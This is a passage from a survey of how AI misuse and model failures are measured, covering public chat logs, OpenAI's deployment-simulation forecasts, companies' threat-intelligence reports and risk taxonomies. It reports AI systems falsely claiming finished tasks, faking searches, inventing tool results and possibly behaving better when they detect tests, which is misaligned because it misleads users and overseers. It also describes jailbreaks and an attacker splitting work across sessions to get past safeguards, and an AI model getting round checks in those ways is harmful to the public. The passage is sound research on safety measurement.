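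The comparison assumes that Claude's ratings are correct. In the sample of 200 conversations, their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.84, so they are reasonable but imperfect. A bigger problem is that the classifiers and the rating model can miss the same thing. The search-engine spam would probably have had low ratings and few flags, so it would have looked like harmless marketing on the chart. Averages can also hide a few bad cases. If five out of a thousand translation requests in a cluster come from scammers, neither measure will change noticeably.

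A high rating is also not the same as evidence of wrongdoing. The scale's example for a score of 4 includes conversations about possible self-harm, in which the user is more likely to be in danger than to threaten anyone else. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish what a user intends, especially when someone spreads a plan over several requests to different models. They also say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations.

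The published results also cover only people who use the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, not business subscriptions or the API. Anthropic's safety team does run Clio on some API traffic, but the paper includes no results from those runs. A company that builds its own product on Claude, such as the studio with the dating apps, would therefore not appear in the published clusters.

### WildChat

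The best-known public log, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), came from offering people free access to ChatGPT. The researchers put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice that the researchers could collect and publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, people at 204,736 IP addresses produced just over a million conversations. About 22% of the addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China.

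The researchers ran every message through two classifiers, OpenAI's Moderation tool and the open-source Detoxify. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers read examples that only one had flagged, most were toxic. Each classifier therefore misses many toxic messages that the other catches, and some probably get past both.

Zhao and colleagues report that 88.51% of the user messages that Moderation flagged were sexual. The breakdown in their appendix implies a share closer to 98%, though it may count a different set of messages.

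Many users copied jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's restrictions, from social media and other websites instead of inventing their own. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times. One, designed to produce erotic stories, was used 3,903 times by 211 users and worked about 62% of the time, while a famous general-purpose jailbreak worked only 16% of the time. But a jailbreak counted as successful when a toxicity classifier flagged the reply, which favors prompts that ask for erotica. A persuasive but politely worded scam email would have counted as a failure.

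Zhao and colleagues think most users had some connection with the technology industry, since few other people visit Hugging Face. Links to the chatbots also circulated on several Reddit forums, whose members may be overrepresented. The researchers suspect that the lack of registration attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid under their own names. If so, WildChat overstates how much of ordinary chatbot use is sexual. It may understate organized crime, because a professional scammer would have little reason to let their conversations be published when paid accounts were available.

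Some of the traffic may not be conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a later release, WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025. The daily numbers of conversations and IP addresses show huge spikes late in that period, so the paper uses only conversations from before September 2024. Even the original WildChat contains a great many requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. These requests stand out in a Clio analysis by Tamkin and colleagues and on the maps in *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing public logs.

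Researchers can also filter out misuse before analyzing conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studies how ChatGPT fails its users, using 100,000 conversations sampled from WildChat after discarding those tagged as adversarial or explicit. The filter suits that purpose, but it removes almost all of the content that makes up most of the toxicity figures, so the sample doesn't represent how people use chatbots overall.

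### LMSYS-Chat-1M and ToxicChat

The other large log is more like a red-team exercise. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations with 25 models from a free website they ran between April and August 2023, which also required no registration. One part of the site was Chatbot Arena, where visitors compared the answers of two models. The team says most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out and test the latest models.

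They embedded the prompts from 100,000 of the English conversations directly, instead of summarizing them first, using the same embedding model as Clio. They then grouped the prompts into 20 clusters with k-means, and GPT-4 wrote the cluster descriptions. Five clusters were about coding and software, and three were about unsafe topics. Two others contained many copies of the same template, which someone had probably submitted with a script. The researchers did not remove duplicates and caution that cluster sizes may not reflect what people really talk about.

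When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, they found more attempts to test the models' limits than in Claude's own traffic, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Some of these people may have wanted the content for its own sake, while others were probably checking whether the model would produce it, as Anthropic's crowdworkers had been paid to do. The text of a request isn't enough to tell the two apart. The dataset is therefore partly a log of informal, unpaid red teaming, and a comparison that uses it as a record of real misuse is to some extent comparing two sets of red-team attacks.

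Both research teams used OpenAI's Moderation tool, which allows a rough comparison:

| Moderation category | WildChat, share of turns | LMSYS-Chat-1M, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 5.93% | 3.40% |
| Harassment | 0.70% | 2.12% |
| Violence | 0.79% | 0.95% |
| Hate | 0.14% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.09% |

The columns use different units, since a conversation counts as flagged if any message in it is flagged. A conversation can also fall into several categories. The tool flagged 54,427 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, or 5.4%. Harassment made up a much larger share of these than of the flagged content in WildChat. This is consistent with many of the site's users trying to provoke the models, though it may have other causes.

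The table has no row for fraud, malware, drugs or surveillance because the classifier had no such categories. People may well have asked for help with all of these.

The amount of harmful content in a log also depends on which models it covers. Vicuna-13B, an open model, was the default on the website, and 3% of its conversations contained a flagged message from the user. For the larger Vicuna-33B, 23% did, and most of the flagged replies were sexual. Perhaps users had heard that this model would answer such requests, or a few people used it very heavily. Zheng and colleagues did not remove repeated prompts from these counts, so a single script could have had a large effect.

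They also found many harmful conversations that OpenAI's Moderation tool had missed. They mixed 110 such messages with some harmless ones and asked several models to classify them. GPT-4 did best, with an accuracy score of 0.71 out of 1, while an updated version of OpenAI's tool scored 0.36. Llama-2-7B-chat scored zero because it refused nearly all requests to classify the messages, and Claude 2 refused some. A model trained to avoid harmful content can therefore be a poor judge of it, and a similar reluctance may explain part of Clio's lower accuracy on harmful topics.

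Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, examined this weakness more closely by building a benchmark from real users' questions to an open-source chatbot and testing existing detection models on it. The models, which had been trained on collections of toxic text mostly from social media, did poorly. Users can ask a chatbot for something harmful in civil language, without the open insults that make a post recognizably toxic. The published rates for the public logs are therefore likely to be too low, probably most of all for polite requests.

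Public logs also supply prompts for red-team tests. Zheng and colleagues tested six models with 50 jailbreak conversations from their log, using prompts that visitors had written for their own reasons. The jailbreaks worked on Llama-2-13B-chat 16% of the time and on Alpaca-13B 74% of the time.

### Forecasting failures from earlier conversations

Outside researchers cannot check how closely a public log resembles a company's private traffic, but OpenAI can, and it published such a check in June 2026. The check uses deployment simulation, a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain in detail in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take a random sample of users' conversations with an older model and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased new model writes the next reply, and another model checks that reply for about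 20 kinds of failure, including disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and dishonest behavior, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast of its rate in the new model, and after release the researchers measure the true rate in the same way.

They express the error as a factor:

error = max(predicted rate / actual rate, actual rate / predicted rate)

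A forecast of half the true rate and a forecast of twice the true rate both have an error of 2.

Williams and colleagues tested deployment simulation on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, covering four models of the GPT-5 series. They compared it with one of OpenAI's regular safety tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the true rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 out of 13 cases. The difficult prompts got it right in 7, which is close to chance.

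For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the difficult prompts on nonviolent wrongdoing, which covers help with illegal acts that involve no physical violence. From that test, the researchers estimated 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The true rate in ChatGPT was 11.4, and deployment simulation had predicted 12.0. A model can evidently learn to handle known hard cases while still failing on requests that nobody selected. But the difficult prompts gave better estimates than the simulation did for three of the nine categories that the researchers could compare, including harassment and self-harm.

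For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did no better overall than the simpler method of assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better where rates changed a lot. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behave.

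Another advantage of realistic conversations is that models are less likely to classify them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it correctly classified at least 98.9% of the material from every conventional evaluation as tests. It mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests, and the rate for simulated deployments was similar. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so conventional tests may overstate how well it behaves.

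### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replaced OpenAI's private conversations with about 100,000 from WildChat. Five recent OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to every conversation, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in 19 categories. The researchers then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. A sample of this size has a floor. If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 replies is

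1 − (1 − p)^100,000

which reaches 95% when p is about 0.003%. Rarer failures may not appear at all.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were within a factor of about 3 of the true rates on average. In a slightly different analysis of the same models, Williams and colleagues report factors of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent private data. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, and better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, written for much weaker models by visitors to a free website. Individual predictions were much less reliable, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

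WildChat did far worse in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, including inventing tool results and promising to work in the background. Errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with an overall average of about 3, and Sheahan and Carroll do not explain the discrepancy. The larger figure may include the two older models, or a few very large errors may dominate it. It still makes sense that WildChat did worse in these categories, because its conversations contain almost nothing like the long tasks with many tools that people now give to agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

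The researchers also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that both covered, the ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest this may be because Petri's overall scores partly reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, so the agreement may not mean that everyday chats are enough to expose dangerous tendencies. An OpenAI model could also be biased when judging OpenAI's products, though using another OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the order.

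Even OpenAI's private sample covers only part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the API, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats (which aren't kept in the user's history), and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime has more reason than most people to use Temporary Chats or withhold their data. The researchers add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not turn up in a simulation of one million.

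All of these rates measure how often a model fails, not how often users want something harmful. Suppose users ask for help with a crime in 1,000 of 100,000 messages and the model complies with 1% of those requests. The failure rate is 10 per 100,000. It is also 10 if users ask for such help in only 20 messages and the model complies with half. The rate for hateful content in ChatGPT was 11.4 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. Rates drifted even while a single model was in use, so users may account for some of the change, but their demand for hateful content is unlikely to have risen and fallen with OpenAI's releases. The rates also leave out misuse of acceptable replies, such as when a scammer asks for an ordinary translation and gets one.

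## What developers' threat-intelligence reports record

An acceptable reply looks the same whether or not the user misuses it, so investigators have to look at who is asking and what else they are doing. Several AI companies have teams that do this and publish some of their findings. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks.

### How a case gets into a report

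Investigations often start when one of the company's own detection systems flags something, but they can also start with a tip. Anthropic learned of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. Anthropic found another operation, in Kenya, after OpenAI told it about repeat offenders on ChatGPT.

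The investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same people, because one conversation rarely provides enough evidence. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The links may be technical. In two of Anthropic's Chinese surveillance cases, the users reached Claude through the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. An operation can also include much innocent work. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were writing software for attack drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance jobs.

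Developers also try to work out who is behind the accounts, which is called attribution. Sometimes the users reveal who they are. People working for three Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to sign up despite Anthropic's block on access from Iran, then repeatedly mentioned their employers and roles to Claude. Where the evidence is weaker, Anthropic states how confident it is. For instance, it has only low confidence that someone who used Claude to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of the agency itself.

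The company bans the accounts, adjusts its detection systems and, where it sees fit, passes information to authorities and other companies. It also decides what to publish. For its September 2026 report, Anthropic picked notable and novel cases. It named governments and companies in most areas, but withheld countries and institutions in its cases of possible biological misuse. The reports therefore omit operations that the company did not detect, that investigators could not reconstruct, or that the company found too ordinary or too sensitive to describe.

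### Anthropic's cases from 2026

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It contains nine case studies of influence operations and one of fraud, though influence operations are unlikely to be nine times as common as fraud.

In one of the cyber cases, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. The activist worked alone, used AI agents for much of the work, and ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, which give software access to a model at the key owner's expense. The attacks were therefore mixed in with legitimate customers' traffic. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took data including records of party donors and members. A search service on the dark web then let people look up by name anyone connected with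 the targeted political movement. Anthropic classifies all of this as a cyber operation, though the people listed in the database might consider it surveillance.

The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used stolen passwords, phishing and flaws in unpatched software, as others had for years. None of the cases depended on an entirely new kind of attack. In most of them, though, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it stole.

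In the Central African Republic operation, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to turn prescribed talking points into daily material for a local radio station, written to seem like the work of local journalists. The user also had Claude do office work, such as drafting employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommending which employees to fire. When Claude pointed out that the criteria for scoring staff were political, the user gave them neutral names and continued. Claude refused, however, to name real people as militants, which the user wanted so that the security forces would act against them.

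Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to a single community on one platform) to Category Six. It put the radio operation in Category Four. Of the seven other operations it rated, three were in Category Three, three in Category Two and one in Category One. The ratings may be low partly because Anthropic can catch an operation while people are still preparing the material. Once they post it, Anthropic has to rely on public sources and other companies to track it.

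The surveillance case with the most potential victims is in Mali. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude as the main engineer of a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic says the customer was Mali's state intelligence service. The system can write a dossier on any phone number, and at the consultant's request this feature no longer checks for a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not stop the system, which runs on local computers with a different model. Claude's logs therefore cover only the system's construction, not the spying that followed.

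Requests for surveillance software can look much like other programming requests. When two Iranian security units explicitly asked Claude to profile people or write propaganda, it refused, but its safeguards let through many of their requests for help with surveillance tools.

The weapons cases include a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The members hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why.

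Another weapons case involved purchasing rather than engineering. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude find suppliers and draft price inquiries and tender documents, probably for Russian government and defense customers. Anthropic says that such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request looks mundane. But this manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, and the briefings described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

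The only fraud case is the Chinese studio whose dating apps passed Claude off as real people. Its users saw about three artificial personas for every real person. The studio paid the real people to do things that Claude could not, such as live video calls, and another company's model suggested short replies for them to send. A third model made profile pictures. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, an average of up to 94 for each of the 25,000 people who received them. A developer that saw only the requests for profile pictures would have had little chance of recognizing the fraud.

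Illicit distillation differs from the other areas because the immediate victim is the developer. Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, and counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The campaign aimed to collect examples of Claude's reasoning on programming and other long tasks. Each request may be harmless on its own. Anthropic argues that the danger comes later, because a model trained on these examples can gain abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons without Claude's safeguards.

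In a related case, Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. One of them, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance camera data on a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Moonshot's misuse of Claude thus led to a second kind of misuse by one of its customers.

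### Which areas were new

Anthropic's three threat reports of 2025, published in March, August and November, covered influence operations, fraud and cyberattacks. Their cases included a commercial influence network, a chatbot that wrote messages for romance scammers, and a largely automated espionage campaign. Anthropic lists conventional weapons among the categories of misuse it has identified since the November report, and it first disclosed illicit distillation in February 2026. It believes that no company had previously published evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform, but it makes no such claim about surveillance.

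A new heading can appear in these reports because people have started doing something or because a company has started looking for it. Illicit distillation predates Anthropic's first disclosure, since OpenAI had drawn attention to it in early 2025. It is harder to tell whether weapons misuse is new. Anthropic recently introduced classifiers for weapons development and explosives, so later reports may well contain more weapons cases even if the number of people building weapons with Claude stays the same.

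### A study of 832 banned accounts

A large sample can show what attackers usually do better than a few remarkable cases can. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the behavior in a summary of each account's activity to ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' methods that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. The catalog lists techniques for achieving 14 aims that an attacker may have at different stages, such as getting into a network or stealing data. ATT&CK calls these aims "tactics", which are unrelated to tactics for getting past a model's refusal.

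The matching produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, or an average of 16.7 observations per account. This is very close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so each observation probably means that one account used one technique, however many times, rather than that a separate attack took place.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
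| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | 6.5% |

560 accounts used Claude for malware, but only 54 used it to move through a network they had broken into. Some of the data collection may also be preparation, since a person can write a program that collects files without access to a victim's computer.

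Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three components:

risk = threat posed by the actor + contribution of the model + actual or possible impact

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, so the result is zero if any component is zero. Someone who had written working malware but had no known victim could therefore score zero. Adding the components instead gives this person a score above zero. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

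Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The accounts' behavior changed much less. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Many accounts may have scored near the boundary between low and medium risk, where a small change could move them across it. The researchers also report that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the 832 accounts cannot establish this because they include only banned accounts with enough detail to analyze.

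Changes in the use of individual techniques are harder to interpret. Account discovery, in which an attacker looks for valid accounts inside a compromised system, rose by 8.9% between the two halves, while phishing fell by 8.6%. The full study and Anthropic's summary of it, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), both give these changes as percentages, not percentage points, and neither gives the starting rates. If 20% of accounts had used Claude for phishing in the first half, a fall of 8.6% would leave 18.3%, while a fall of 8.6 percentage points would leave 11.4%. The changes are fairly small if the wording is accurate. The change in risk scores is large by either measure, at 22.6 percentage points or 67%.

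Anthropic takes the two changes as a sign that attackers are using AI at later stages of their operations. The figures are consistent with that, as is a 12% fall in the building of malware and other attack tools. But work inside victims' networks was still rare over the full year.

### What the ATT&CK catalog could not express

The account with the highest possible score, 100, belonged to the espionage campaign that Anthropic had described in November 2025. The attackers used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. The software they had built around Claude Code set them apart. It let the model move from one stage of an attack to the next, choose what to do and which data to collect, and act on those choices with very little human input.

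MITRE's ATT&CK catalog has no entries for an AI agent running an attack unattended. Two attackers can have identical lists of techniques even if one typed every command and the other left the attack to an agent. All 13,873 observations fit the catalog, but this is weak evidence that the catalog is complete, because the researchers were counting techniques and techniques are what it lists. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add the missing behavior.

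Other familiar signs of a dangerous attacker also predicted risk poorly. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Anthropic notes in its summary that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The choice of product made no measurable difference, and 80% of the attackers used Claude Code. The best single marker of high risk was moving through a network after a break-in, which was rare. The 54 accounts that did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

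These findings come from the company that designed the score. If Guru and colleagues had given less weight to the model's contribution, some accounts that did hands-on work might have ranked lower. They checked one such choice by leaving technical skill out of the score. The order of the accounts hardly changed, and the top six stayed the same.

### How OpenAI and Google divide up misuse

OpenAI publishes more often than Anthropic, and each report tends to cover less. Its February 2026 report covered romance scams, fake legal services, influence campaigns and state-linked harassment, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*. The June report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers just two networks of accounts, both probably Chinese. In August, OpenAI described the scam network in Poipet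 and a Russian operation. The Russian operation used a fake index of "sovereignty" to promote pro-Russian views, according to Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026).

Google arranges its material mostly by what attackers do at each stage of an attack. The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that AI saved attackers time on reconnaissance, social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) and malware. State-backed groups also used it to research publicly known software flaws and for work after a break-in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. The May 2026 edition puts more emphasis on how attackers exploit software flaws. It draws on use of Google's model Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary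 that investigates break-ins for the victims. Through Mandiant, Google can learn about some attacks even when the attackers used another company's model.

All three companies report attempts to copy their models, but they describe the culprits differently. Google (2026) reports frequent attempts by private-sector organizations worldwide. Anthropic names seven Chinese AI developers. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, which covers a note OpenAI published in November 2026, OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and attributes some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. Anthropic's list includes both DeepSeek and Moonshot.

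Only Anthropic's report has conventional weapons as a main heading, but this is weak evidence that weapons engineers avoid ChatGPT and Gemini. Anthropic says it alerted other companies when it found that people in its weapons cases were also active on their platforms. The other developers may have banned such accounts without writing about them, or categorized them differently.

Companies can also put closely related activity under different headings. Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", runs a popular X account that collects protest footage from China. One of the networks in OpenAI's June report asked ChatGPT to write insults to post at him, and the model refused. OpenAI classifies that case as an influence operation. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese police unit that used Claude to help track the same account, and it classifies the case as surveillance. The other network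 in OpenAI's report asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring "key persons" on social media. OpenAI mentions this request within an influence case, so a count of headings alone would miss it.

Some operations hardly appear in any developer's logs because anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. OpenAI learned from a case it published in February that a Chinese strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasizes Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI says it does not know why the two networks in its June report used an American model instead.

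### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside the companies can read the conversations behind these reports, so outsiders cannot confirm how investigators linked two accounts, how much the model helped, or which cases the company left out. Guru and colleagues released their results in an interactive tool, but they anonymized the accounts, so readers can explore the numbers but cannot check the evidence for them.

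The companies also have interests in what they report. Anthropic accuses its competitors of fraud in its distillation cases, and it repeatedly mentions in its report that its newest models have stronger safeguards. One of the two networks in OpenAI's June report criticized the construction of data centers, on which OpenAI depends, and OpenAI linked the other to accounts claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI calls those claims entirely false, and readers have to take its word for it. Although a bigger threat would have drawn more attention, OpenAI put the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale and found no sign that it had spread.

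Both companies also disclose unflattering details. In one surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report for a student at a Chinese police academy, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". In another, Claude helped across many sessions and no safeguard interrupted it. A company that wanted only to advertise its safety work would probably have left these details out.

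Outsiders can check parts of some cases because the operators left traces elsewhere. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites with a French advertising agency and published a sample of their addresses. It observed the sites publishing nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and anyone with archived copies could compare the texts and times. For the Russian espionage group that automatically rebuilt its malware, Anthropic cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi. In 2023, journalists at Forbidden Stories described the products of one surveillance company, and three years later Anthropic caught an account that appeared to be building something similar.

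Such traces are good evidence that an operation existed but much weaker evidence of what the model contributed, since a fake article looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Developers also exchange tips, so agreement between them is not fully independent evidence. For example, the Kenyan case appears in Anthropic's report because OpenAI had noticed something first.

Even the full logs can lead investigators to overestimate an operation, because the people in them lie to their employers. In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation that had set up a fake research center in Latin America and hired local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI rated it Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation, partly because politicians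 in several countries had commented publicly as a result. But the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely claim credit for, and OpenAI could not corroborate everything in the operators' internal reports.

Collections of publicly reported incidents provide a rough check on developers' reports, because their compilers do not depend on a developer's private logs. In 2024, Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Generative AI Misuse*, a taxonomy based on about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In most of them, people used the tools' readily available capabilities instead of attacking the tools. They often imitated real people or fabricated evidence, and common aims included swaying public opinion and fraud. The collection is old, and it covers images, audio and video as well as text, but it supports the developers' claim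 that fraud and influence operations are recurring uses of AI. It is a much weaker test of their claims about surveillance, procurement or illicit distillation, since journalists would seldom hear of these and the victims may never find out.

In 2025, Pierre Le Jeune and colleagues published *RealHarm*, a dataset of problematic conversations with AI systems, also drawn from public incident reports. They considered each incident from the viewpoint of the organization that had deployed the system. The most common hazard was misinformation, and the most common harm to the organization was damage to its reputation. These results are very different from Anthropic's seven areas, but both records can be accurate. A customer who gets a false answer from a company's chatbot can post a screenshot, while a procurement manager who gets a useful email from Claude has a strong reason to keep it secret.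 Many chatbot failures also involve no wrongdoer, so a threat-intelligence team would have no reason to open a case.

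## How to match categories from different sources

Records of red teaming and of misuse also use different units. Ganguli and colleagues counted attempts, the public chat-log datasets count conversations or single messages, Anthropic's study of cyber misuse counted banned accounts, and threat-intelligence reports describe whole operations. The choice of unit can greatly change a hazard's share of the total.

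In an invented example, one fraud ring holds 50 conversations on each of its 40 accounts, and 400 unconnected people each ask once for a racist joke.

| Unit | Fraud | Racist jokes | Fraud's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or groups | 1 | 400 | 0.2% |
| Accounts | 40 | 400 | 9% |
| Conversations | 2,000 | 400 | 83% |

All three shares are correct. An outsider would need to know how many accounts each operation has and how many conversations each account holds to convert one share into another, and companies publish these figures for only a few cases. Anthropic's September 2026 report contains far more case studies of influence operations than of fraud, but the largest distillation campaign would probably outweigh everything else if the measure were exchanges with the model.

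The totals differ too. Nearly everything in a red-team dataset is an attempt at harm, because that was the testers' job, while most conversations in a chat log are innocent. About 9% of the 2022 attempts concerned race and racism, and OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 0.14% of the messages in WildChat as hateful. The gap is mostly due to the innocent messages in WildChat's total. Leaving them out doesn't solve the problem, because the total then depends on what a classifier can flag. The Moderation tool had no category for fraud, so fraud would be missing from a total of flagged messages, and every other category would look more common than it is.

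It is safer to ask whether a hazard occurs in each source at all, and in what form. Even this question requires a way to decide whether two categories are the same.

### Crosswalks between existing labels

A crosswalk takes the least work because it needs only the two lists of labels, not the conversations behind them. For example, Harandizadeh and colleagues matched topics in two steps, taking their final categories from Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 prompts that a responsible model should decline. They matched the topic on illegal drugs to "making & smuggling drugs", then to "Illegal Drugs and Substances", and finally to the broad heading "Malicious Uses".

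Matching categories in two steps works well for drugs, which have a category on every list, but other topics ended up in categories that don't fit. The researchers labeled 358 attempts about disposing of a dead body as advice on violence and organized crime, which their crosswalk maps to "Terrorist Activities". Each step may look reasonable, but questions about hiding a corpse usually aren't about terrorism. If each step categorizes 90% of the material correctly and the errors are independent, only about 81% ends up in the right category.

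Broad categories also hide differences. This crosswalk puts theft, weapons, vandalism, human trafficking and child abuse under "Assisting Illegal Activities", so two sources could both have entries there without sharing a single crime.

A conversation can also involve several hazards. A transcript in Anthropic's dataset can have up to six tags, but Harandizadeh and colleagues used only the first when they checked their crosswalk. An attempt to plan a racist assault could therefore count as violence or as discrimination, depending on which tag came first.

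Analysts can also miss a match because two organizations use different headings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their cases about the dissident Li Ying.

### One codebook for both sources

A codebook is a list of categories with rules for applying them. A researcher has people or a model read all the material from both sources and label it again with the codebook, instead of translating the old labels.

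AIR 2024 is the most detailed candidate among published lists of AI risks that draw on policy documents. As *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) explains, its compilers went line by line through eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They extracted every risk that the documents named and grouped similar ones by hand. They avoided using language models for this, in case a model invented something. The result has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories:

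| Top-level category | Third-level categories | Detailed risks |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 8 | 145 |

The share of the 314 risks that a source covers is a poor measure of the source's breadth, because the list is less varied than it sounds. The compilers produced 72 of the risks by combining ways of violating privacy with types of sensitive data, and 60 by combining discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, such as religion or age. Together, these combinations make up 42% of the list. A red team that tested only discrimination could cover 60 risks, more than the entire societal category, which includes deception, political manipulation and defamation.

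The full list, which *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) reprints, has overlapping entries for spear phishing (a deceptive message aimed at a particular person), phishing and impersonation. An email from someone posing as a bank manager could fit all three, and two careful readers could easily choose differently. Using broader categories reduces such disagreements but loses detail. AIR-Bench 2024 compares other safety tests with the list's 45 broader categories, and one of those tests, SALAD-Bench, covers 71% of them. But a category can count as covered even when most of the risks in it are missing. Harassment, for example, contains 11 detailed risks, and no company's policy mentioned more than about half of them.

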